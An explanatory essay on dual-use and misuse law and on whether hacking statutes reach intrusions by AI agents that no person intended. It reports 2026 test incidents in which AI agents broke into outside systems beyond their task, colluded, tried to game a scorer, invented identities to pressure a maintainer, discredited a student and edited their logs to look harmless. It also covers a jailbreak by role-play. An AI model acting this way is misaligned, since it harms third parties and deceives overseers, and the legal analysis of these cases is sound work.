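# Dual-Use and Misuse Controls When No Human Intends the Harm

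## What do dual-use and misuse controls assume about the person behind the harm?

Knowledge, materials or technology are dual-use if they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A fermenter can grow yeast for a brewery or bacteria for a weapon. A program that checks a company's network for weak points can also help a thief get in. Several bodies of law try to prevent such harm. Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, governments and funders screen some experiments in the life sciences, and computer-crime statutes punish people who enter systems without permission.

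These regimes developed separately, but most of them assume that harm occurs when a person obtains a capability that does nothing by itself, such as a chemical, a published method or a piece of software, and deliberately uses it to cause harm. This is usually called misuse. Harm that no person intended, from error, failure or unforeseen behaviour, is an accident, and mostly falls under other rules, such as those on laboratory safety. The assumption fits AI agents poorly, because they choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, and the harmful step may be one that no person chose.

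### Two meanings of dual use

The older meaning of dual use distinguishes civil from military uses. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, traced the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction that already treated the idea as familiar. EU export law still uses this meaning. Its official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses. The newer meaning distinguishes beneficial from harmful uses. In *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), an ethics professor at the University of Pennsylvania dated it to the period after 2001, when Australian scientists accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus.

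In that experiment, as described in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007), scientists wanted an infectious contraceptive to control plagues of mice. They spliced a gene that helps regulate the immune system into a mild mousepox virus. The new strain killed even mice that were naturally resistant or vaccinated, and the same fairly simple technique might let smallpox overcome its vaccine. The experiment is an obvious case of dual use if the term means beneficial and harmful, but a doubtful one if it means civil and military. The Pennsylvania professor pointed out that a highly lethal virus is very hard to control after release, which makes it a poor weapon for an army, though this might not deter an apocalyptic cult. Two reports from the US National Academies, in 2004 and 2017, therefore rejected export controls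 as a way to handle such research. Conversely, a drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use that is beneficial.

Lawmakers have run into the same problem with surveillance technology. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European and American companies had supplied monitoring systems to police and intelligence services in Middle Eastern and North African states, some of which used them for repression. *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021) describes how the European Commission then proposed to widen the definition of dual-use items to include these systems. Member states resisted, and the 2021 law kept the old definition and added a separate control for surveillance items. There is a similar split over AI. The 2023 US executive order on AI applied the term "dual-use" to general-purpose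 models because of what they might be able to do, such as help develop biological weapons or exploit software flaws. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that the EU's AI Act does not use the term for models. The beneficial/harmful sense is the one that matters for AI agents, since a break-in at a private firm can do a lot of damage without any military involvement.

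Either way, the concept of dual use assumes that someone uses the research. The mousepox result was itself an accident, and it became the standard dual-use case because somebody else might repeat it with smallpox. Miller and Selgelid distinguish the original users of research from secondary users who put it to some other purpose. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, go further and make the wrongdoer part of the definition, describing the research that worries them as beneficial work open to misuse by "those wishing to cause harm". Some ethicists dislike the emphasis on intentions. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, argues that focusing on what researchers intended misses how risks build up as their work passes from one user to the next, though the users in that account are still human.

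### The person, the purpose and the item

A control on a dual-use capability can depend on who the person is, what the person wants or knows, or what the item can do. American export rules consider all three. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs them, says in *Part 732* that an exporter's duties depend on five kinds of fact: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. What the item is concerns capability. Destination is a rough guide to both the recipient and the purpose. To check the recipient, the exporter consults a list of people with whom trade is off limits. The rule on purpose is that the end-use "cannot be a bad end-use". The recipient's other activities matter because the recipient might, say, arrange finance or freight for a weapons project on the side.

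Lists of controlled items look like an exception because they seem to depend only on what an item can do, and an exporter's first checks don't involve the customer's intentions. The exporter looks up the product on the Commerce Control List to find the reasons for control, which for gravity meters (entry 6A007) are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then finds the destination's row in a table called the Country Chart and checks the columns for those reasons. An X in any of them means that the sale needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies.

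But the chart can show an X for one country and a blank for another, even though the item is the same. The difference reflects the government's estimate of who is likely to end up with the item in each country and what they would do with it. In that sense, a list is a judgement about likely users, which officials make in advance and for whole groups at once. For items that need a licence for almost every destination, the danger of the item itself matters more. Group judgements are crude, and Bromley and Brockmann note that EU controls also cover software for self-driving cars and chemicals for making toothpaste. The individual user is considered at the licence application, when an EU exporter has to tell the authorities about the end-user and the end-use. Unlisted items can also be controlled because of their intended purpose. According to EUR-Lex, an item on no list still needs authorisation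 if somebody intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a rule known as a catch-all control.

### The ladder of mental elements

The law has graded terms for what a person wanted or knew. A mental element is the state of mind a rule requires before someone is liable. The clearest definitions are in the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes issued in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is not itself law, but most US states use its classification, according to The ALI Adviser, the institute's own site. The Code defines four mental states. Strict liability, which requires none of them, is a fifth level.

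Suppose a farmer burns the stubble off a field and the neighbour's barn burns down too.

| Mental element | What the rule asks | The farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (the Code's word is "purpose") | Was it the person's conscious object to burn the barn? | Lights the field in order to burn the barn |
| Knowledge | Was the person aware that the barn was practically certain to burn? | Only wants a clear field, but knows that in this wind the barn will go up |
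| Recklessness | Did the person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the barn? | Sees that sparks might reach the barn and carries on |
| Negligence | Should the person have been aware of such a risk? | Never thinks about the wind, as any careful farmer would |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's state of mind | Checks the forecast and cuts a firebreak, but a freak gust carries a spark across, and the law makes whoever lights a field fire answerable |

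For recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires that the lapse be gross. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. If an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so the farmer who never thought about the wind is not guilty. The text in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* limits strict liability to the minor offences that the Code calls violations, and to other statutes where the legislature clearly meant to impose it. The Code also covers people who avoid finding out. If an offence requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough that the person was aware the fact was highly probable, unless they actually believed it was false.

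The farmer means to light the field at every level of culpability. Only the attitude to the barn changes, because the Code applies the mental element to each part of an offence separately. Similarly, meaning to run an AI agent doesn't establish a person's mental state about the harm it goes on to cause. A prosecutor can't simply apply the test to the software instead, because the Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and an "act" as a bodily movement. The levels of culpability therefore apply to the people and companies around an AI agent.

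The field fire is also a reason not to overstate the problem, because the law has long had ways to hold people liable for harm they didn't want. Misuse controls mostly cover the top two rungs of the ladder of culpability, since they refer to bad end-uses and malevolent third parties, but they could be written to cover lower ones. An assessment of each regime therefore has to establish how far down the ladder it reaches and how much a person on the lower rungs must have been able to foresee.

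### When the person chose neither the harm nor the means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. The term describes what the system does and doesn't imply that it is conscious or has a mind in the legal sense. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also sets aside the philosophical debates about agency. It treats being an AI agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes and adapts its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a human. In the report's hacking example, a chatbot that suggests tactics affects the world only through what the human then does, while a system that is more of an agent plans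 and carries out a whole intrusion from one general instruction.

A typical AI agent is a language model inside a fairly simple program, called scaffolding, that sends the model instructions and turns its replies into commands for a web browser or code interpreter. At the 2024 workshop, participants asked one such agent to reserve a book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Who Owns This Agent* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to show how hard it is to trace an AI agent to its owner.

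The first part of the common pattern, that the capability does nothing by itself, does not hold for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that existing frameworks treat AI systems as "static artifacts" that affect the world only through human users. A fire is not static either, but it spreads without regard to the farmer's goal. An AI agent searching for a way to finish its task can find one that its user never considered and would have refused.

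Very few cases involve no human at all. A developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product or service and runs it, and a user sets the task, though one company may do all three. Chocron and colleagues observe that most capable AI agents depend on a model hosted by a vendor, which records every call to the model against an account that somebody opened. Much more often, people are involved but none of them intended the harm. Chocron and colleagues use "unintentional harm" for cases where the operator does not seek the harmful outcome, and they leave open whether the operator is still responsible.

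Their examples of unintentional harm are of different kinds. In one, a price-monitoring AI agent overwhelms someone else's service because its operator set it up wrongly, which is close to an ordinary malfunction. In another, an AI agent reads an instruction hidden in a web page and starts sending out private data, but whoever planted the instruction intended harm. In the third, a customer-service AI agent instructed to stop people cancelling finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates to harassment. Only this last example is a clear case of undirected harm, meaning harm caused by an AI agent's own choice of means, which no person ordered or wanted. It is not misuse either, at least where misuse means, as in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), that the user supplies the harmful objective.

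Vague instructions make such cases more likely. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) reports that AI agents with coding tools and poorly defined goals have taken steps that should have been off limits, altering their own environment to reach the goal. Suppose an analyst at a transport consultancy asks an AI agent to obtain a dataset of bus journeys held by a university, but doesn't say how. The download page requires a password, which the agent doesn't have. The agent sends the university a request and gets no reply. It then probes the server, finds an unpatched flaw, uses it to get in, copies the dataset and delivers it within the hour.

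The analyst wanted the data for a lawful study and would have waited for permission. The deployer, a software firm, sells the AI agent for office research, and the developer supplied its underlying model. The university's logs show an intruder who exploited a flaw and took the files, but nobody at the three companies ordered or wanted a break-in, or knew of it until it was over. A check on the analyst's identity and purpose would have found nothing wrong.

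## What happened in 2026 when AI agents broke into systems without being told to?

Nearly all the known cases began as tests. Before releasing a model, developers measure how good it is at hacking to decide which safeguards it needs. A common exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the tester hides secret information (the flag) on a practice machine and the AI agent has to break in and fetch it. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product so that they can see what the model can do. The agents in these cases had therefore been told to break into something, but nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the exercise.

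Claims about what an AI agent believed or wanted rest mostly on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, which can be incomplete or misleading.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to capture a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the later trouble to an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server.

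Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. AI agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the package server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. (Two of the three reviewers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group.) OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they assigned work to one another, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task in order to get information for the others.

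Within hours the AI agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by a shortcut. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used credentials that other people had left exposed online. This let them run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, obtain production credentials and some internal data, and download four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a staging post.

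None of this was necessary, even for cheating, because OpenAI's scorer did not read the records. An AI agent that just submitted its flag would have got full marks.

Many of the AI agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was out of bounds. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because it classed the activity as malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a real researcher after a different agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did alert one.

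Early on 12 July, a large share of the AI agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

There had been warnings since May, when an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI found that AI agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. It took the server offline, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed the tests two days later. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but what its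 staff could have foreseen bears on recklessness and negligence.

OpenAI describes the behaviour as misaligned and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other AI agents. "Rare" somewhat understates the problem, because during one of the training runs behind the research model, the model probed surrounding systems out of bounds more often over time and was sometimes rewarded for it. But in preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

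The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes AI agents looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that most wanted information about the scorer. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labeled the main motive as the scorer for about 60 and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The reviewers had no time to check those labels closely, and many agents had both aims.

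### Anthropic's four incidents

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, and a further search turned up a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet. The prompt also did not specify which systems were off limits.

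| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Mostly treated the systems as approved targets | Anthropic discovered the January incident in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | None of the runs stopped for that reason |
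| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained the signs away as features of a simulation | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Ran checks and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet | Realised its mistake and stopped |

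The entry on how Opus 4.6 treated its targets comes from a secondary summary, OffSeq's *Widened scan turns up fourth rogue Claude cyber incident*. The summary also reports that the model retrieved passwords and accessed personal data. Anthropic had not yet studied this incident as closely as the others when it published its full assessment on 9 September.

The package infected fifteen systems, but this was probably less serious than it sounds. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages on purpose to check them for malware, and the public package repository removed this one within an hour. But one company's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to get into that company's live database. Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage in the three incidents disclosed in July. When it disclosed them, Anthropic had reached two of the three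 affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. According to this explanation, the models acted reasonably on a false picture of their surroundings. In September, the company withdrew that judgment and named two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, meaning that they discounted evidence that the setting was real. The other was recklessness, a readiness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of the task.

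The change is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers took the outputs the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time during the incident. The researchers then restarted the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

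A simple mistake about the setting can't explain that second result, because correcting the mistake should have changed the behaviour. A blunter message did work. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders about scope quickly lost their effect, stopping the model 90% of the time when they were the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when they came three turns earlier.

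It is unclear whether Mythos 5 "knew" that it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for inspecting its internal state found only weak signs of a mismatch between that state and what it wrote. Reruns are also imperfect evidence, because a model restarted partway through a bad run may just continue the same behavior.

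The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had seemed encouraging in July because it stopped without prompting, but it kept going in most reruns. Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in this case, so the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

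### The UK tests, with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its AI agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026, with seven models and with the developers' filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

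In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer, and that the agent then used a fake account to discredit the student. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

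These tests complicate the two companies' explanations. Impossible tasks again contributed, because a faulty prompt in some runs led the AI agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in other runs, where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but AISI caught the same model, Mythos 5, editing its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI hadn't told the models to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. It could not say when, or to what extent, the AI agents recognised that their actions were real.

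### Other cases, and how far to trust the record

Meta and Google have also confirmed that models of theirs entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Also in September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The intrusion took place in June, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) quotes Albanese as calling the late notification unacceptable. Officials were still working out what data the agent had reached. *OpenAI's Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post and therefore weak evidence,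 says the agent was researching public spending on medicines and found another way in after meeting a refusal. If that account is right, the case closely matches the bus-journey example, since the instructions included no hacking exercise.

There is firmer evidence of a much smaller incident in ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, pointed to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It couldn't undo the removal. The other customer lost only a place in the queue, but nobody had directed the assistant to cause harm, and it did so outside a test environment and with no filter disabled.

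Almost everything known about the serious intrusions comes from the organisations whose AI agents did the damage. These organisations decided what to search and what to publish, and their first accounts proved unreliable. Anthropic's initial search missed an incident, and its initial diagnosis held for only six weeks. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts had mentioned one or two AI agents. Outside review helps, but it has limits. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read over a thousand unredacted records, but it set the dates they could examine and kept the right to redact non-public information. Their remit did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. There was also so much material that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and they could not rule out that a model involved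 in the attack had misled them about it.

Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006 and AISI found 10 among 122, but these figures don't show how often such runs happen in general. The tasks, access and search methods differed, and the count leaves out any incidents at companies that have not searched their records.

### An intrusion that people did direct

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic, 2025). The group's operators chose roughly 30 target organisations and manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into attacking them, partly by having it play a cybersecurity employee. CircleID's *AI system abused in China-linked cyberattack, says Anthropic* reports that AI did 80 to 90% of the work without direct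 human control and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The 2025 espionage campaign was misuse, even though people did little of the work themselves. It differs from the Hugging Face attack because people picked its victims, whereas nobody at OpenAI picked Hugging Face. The amount of automation doesn't separate the two cases. Deliberate misuse has also continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, from hacking to fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A company that finds an AI agent in its systems therefore has no reason to presume that nobody sent it.

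The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent can't easily find out whether a person intended it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. From these the company could tell that an autonomous system was behind the intrusion, which it announced on 16 July, but not that the system was taking a test. The link to the test emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its AI agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler now advises organisations to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an AI agent's instructions, tools and approvals. In an intrusion like this one, the instructions that would show whether a person chose the target are on the operator's servers, where the victim can't see them.

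## Can computer-crime law reach an intrusion that no human intended?

None of the instructions OpenAI gave its AI agents ordered an attack on Hugging Face. This is a problem for prosecutors because the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is aimed at people who mean to enter a system they have no right to enter. Security researchers have complained for years that the statute is too broad, but when Johnson (2026) asked lawyers about the 2026 intrusions for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, the worry was that it is too narrow.

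Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a plaintiff must prove in a typical civil claim. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The computer must be a "protected computer", which in practice covers almost any computer on the internet, and the loss must reach $5,000 within a year.

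Most of this is easy to show for Hugging Face. The AI agents downloaded four private code repositories, and the investigation and repairs must have cost far more than $5,000. There is also little doubt that the agents lacked authorisation. Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the Supreme Court treats authorisation as a gate that is either up or down. This makes for hard cases, such as that of a police sergeant who took money to run a licence-plate search in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Hugging Face's gate was down, and the AI agents got past it with software exploits and other people's credentials. Access and intent are harder to show.

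### Who accessed the computer?

An AI agent can't be the defendant, so a court has to decide which person or company did the accessing. The leading case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in AI agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the agent, and sued. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. The court relied on an earlier ruling that a company entering Facebook on behalf of users needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users.

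On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. The court's central reasoning, quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, was that the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper who used the tool was therefore the person who accessed Amazon.

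The Assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon argued that these instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The panel disagreed because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they worried that Amazon's theory might make ordinary users criminals.

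The ruling concerns only Amazon's likelihood of success and leaves contract and tort claims open. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an AI agent with more autonomy or a company whose servers contact the website directly.

The reasoning works for shopping because the customer asked for the act. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation, quotes the panel's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. The analyst in the bus-journey example asked for a dataset, not a break-in, which the analyst would have refused, and had no account on the university's server. If the user is always the one who accesses the computer, the analyst has carried out the physical part of a federal offence without knowing it. A rule that protected shoppers from criminal exposure would then increase it for users whose AI agents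 go further than they asked. If the analyst did not access the server, the software firm that deployed the AI agent might have, but the Ninth Circuit left that question for another case.

Wu thinks the route of the messages is a poor test, since AI agents increasingly run on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine. Wu would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. A provider whose agent is carrying out a user's task would presumptively share the user's right of access, and would lose that protection only by using the session for its own purposes. This is a sensible way to settle disputes between shops and software companies, but it helps little with undirected harm. Copying the bus data served only the analyst's task, so under this test access depends on the analyst's rights, and the analyst had no right of access to share. Wu also says that the intent the statute requires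 must be a human's, and finds it in the user whose task it was. In the bus example, the analyst intended the task but not the break-in.

The Hugging Face case is simpler on this element. OpenAI developed the models, deployed them, set the task and ran the AI agents in its own test environment. If an AI agent is the tool of whoever uses it, a court could find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. The prosecution would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

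### Whose intention?

Under the Justice Department's policy for CFAA cases, as Johnson reports it, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, why it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff knew in general that they had no permission to enter other companies' systems. But they didn't learn that their AI agents had been inside Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the last of them out. On the public record, no employee had the knowledge that the policy requires.

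Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. This is hard to dispute, because an employee who wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and then attacked Hugging Face anyway, would have recorded both their intent and their awareness that they lacked authorisation. The employer might be guilty too, since American law can hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs.

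But replacing the AI agent with an employee also supplies the one element that was missing, a state of mind that the law recognises. Ohm's test shows that the CFAA forbids this kind of conduct and that the outcome depends entirely on who carried it out. It doesn't show that OpenAI is guilty under the present statute. Ohm seems to accept this, having said at the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws in some cases (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

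In *AI Gone Rogue*, defence lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some outside connection could count as reckless disregard of a known risk. They point to a clause of the CFAA that applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage".

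That plausibly describes what OpenAI did, especially since the company resumed its tests two days after finding that AI agents had taken control of its package server. But the first half of the clause requires the access itself to be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. Under a similar rule, the farmer who burned the stubble would be liable only for intentionally trespassing in the neighbour's yard and recklessly burning the barn while there. Civil claims have the same problem, because the CFAA lets victims sue only over a violation of the statute.

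Cohen and colleagues also cite two cases in which software caused the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim that the company's remote update had caused unintended damage to a car's system. Both decisions show that a defendant needn't guide each step or want the damage. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. Nobody at OpenAI meant the AI agents to enter any outside company's system, so neither case shows that the law covers an intrusion nobody intended.

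English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real harm online should be an offence.

### Can repeated incidents turn ignorance into knowledge?

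Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in privacy, cybersecurity and AI, thinks AI companies can no longer say they didn't know their models might behave this way. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could make that claim. After a second, third or fourth incident, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

The obvious reply is that knowing that a kind of event is likely is different from knowing about a particular instance of it. A parcel company with ten thousand vans can be nearly certain that one of its drivers will injure somebody this year, but nobody would say that it knowingly injured the cyclist a driver hit on Tuesday. The law requires such a company to take care, and holds it liable if it doesn't.

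That reply is incomplete. Somebody who leaves a bomb in a railway station knows that people will die without knowing who they are, so a company's ignorance of which computer its AI agents will enter can't be decisive. The Model Penal Code requires only practical certainty for knowledge of a result, and the measured rates of overstepping are sometimes high enough to meet that standard. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. If each new run independently carried the same risk, a tester who repeated the exercise 20 times without changing anything would have about a 99% chance of at least one more such run.

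A tester who knew those figures and went ahead would have something very close to knowledge in the Code's sense. This situation is much narrower than the one Kajunju describes, because it requires the same model, the same conditions, no effective fix and many runs. Companies usually change their safeguards after an incident, and nobody has a reliable rate for ordinary use. General awareness that AI agents sometimes break into systems is better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge.

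Even practical certainty that an intrusion will happen may not satisfy the CFAA's intent requirement. In 1986 Congress changed the mental element for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to set a stricter standard. A tester who is sure that a break-in will happen but does everything possible to avoid it arguably knows of the break-in without intending it.

Earlier incidents could matter more under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers a user who gives a capable AI agent a vague objective. The firm suggests that a court may view an organisation that avoided asking how its AI agents get results differently from one that was genuinely surprised by what they did. It says intent is much harder to prove if neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated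 the conduct, but that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could make it easier.

OpenAI had both, since it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had received warnings from May onwards. But its staff did investigate the June alarm and traced it to a test run, so they misjudged the warning rather than avoiding it. The doctrine also gives companies a reason to investigate, whereas under a rule based on actual knowledge, a company could avoid liability by not reading its logs.

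### What governments and litigants have done

On 2 June 2026, before any of these intrusions became public, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage a computer illegally, including by "employing AI agents" to obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order is aimed at people who deliberately use AI agents to break into computers, and as Alston & Bird note, it doesn't expand what the CFAA covers. OpenAI, by contrast, employed AI agents for a test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test was scored.

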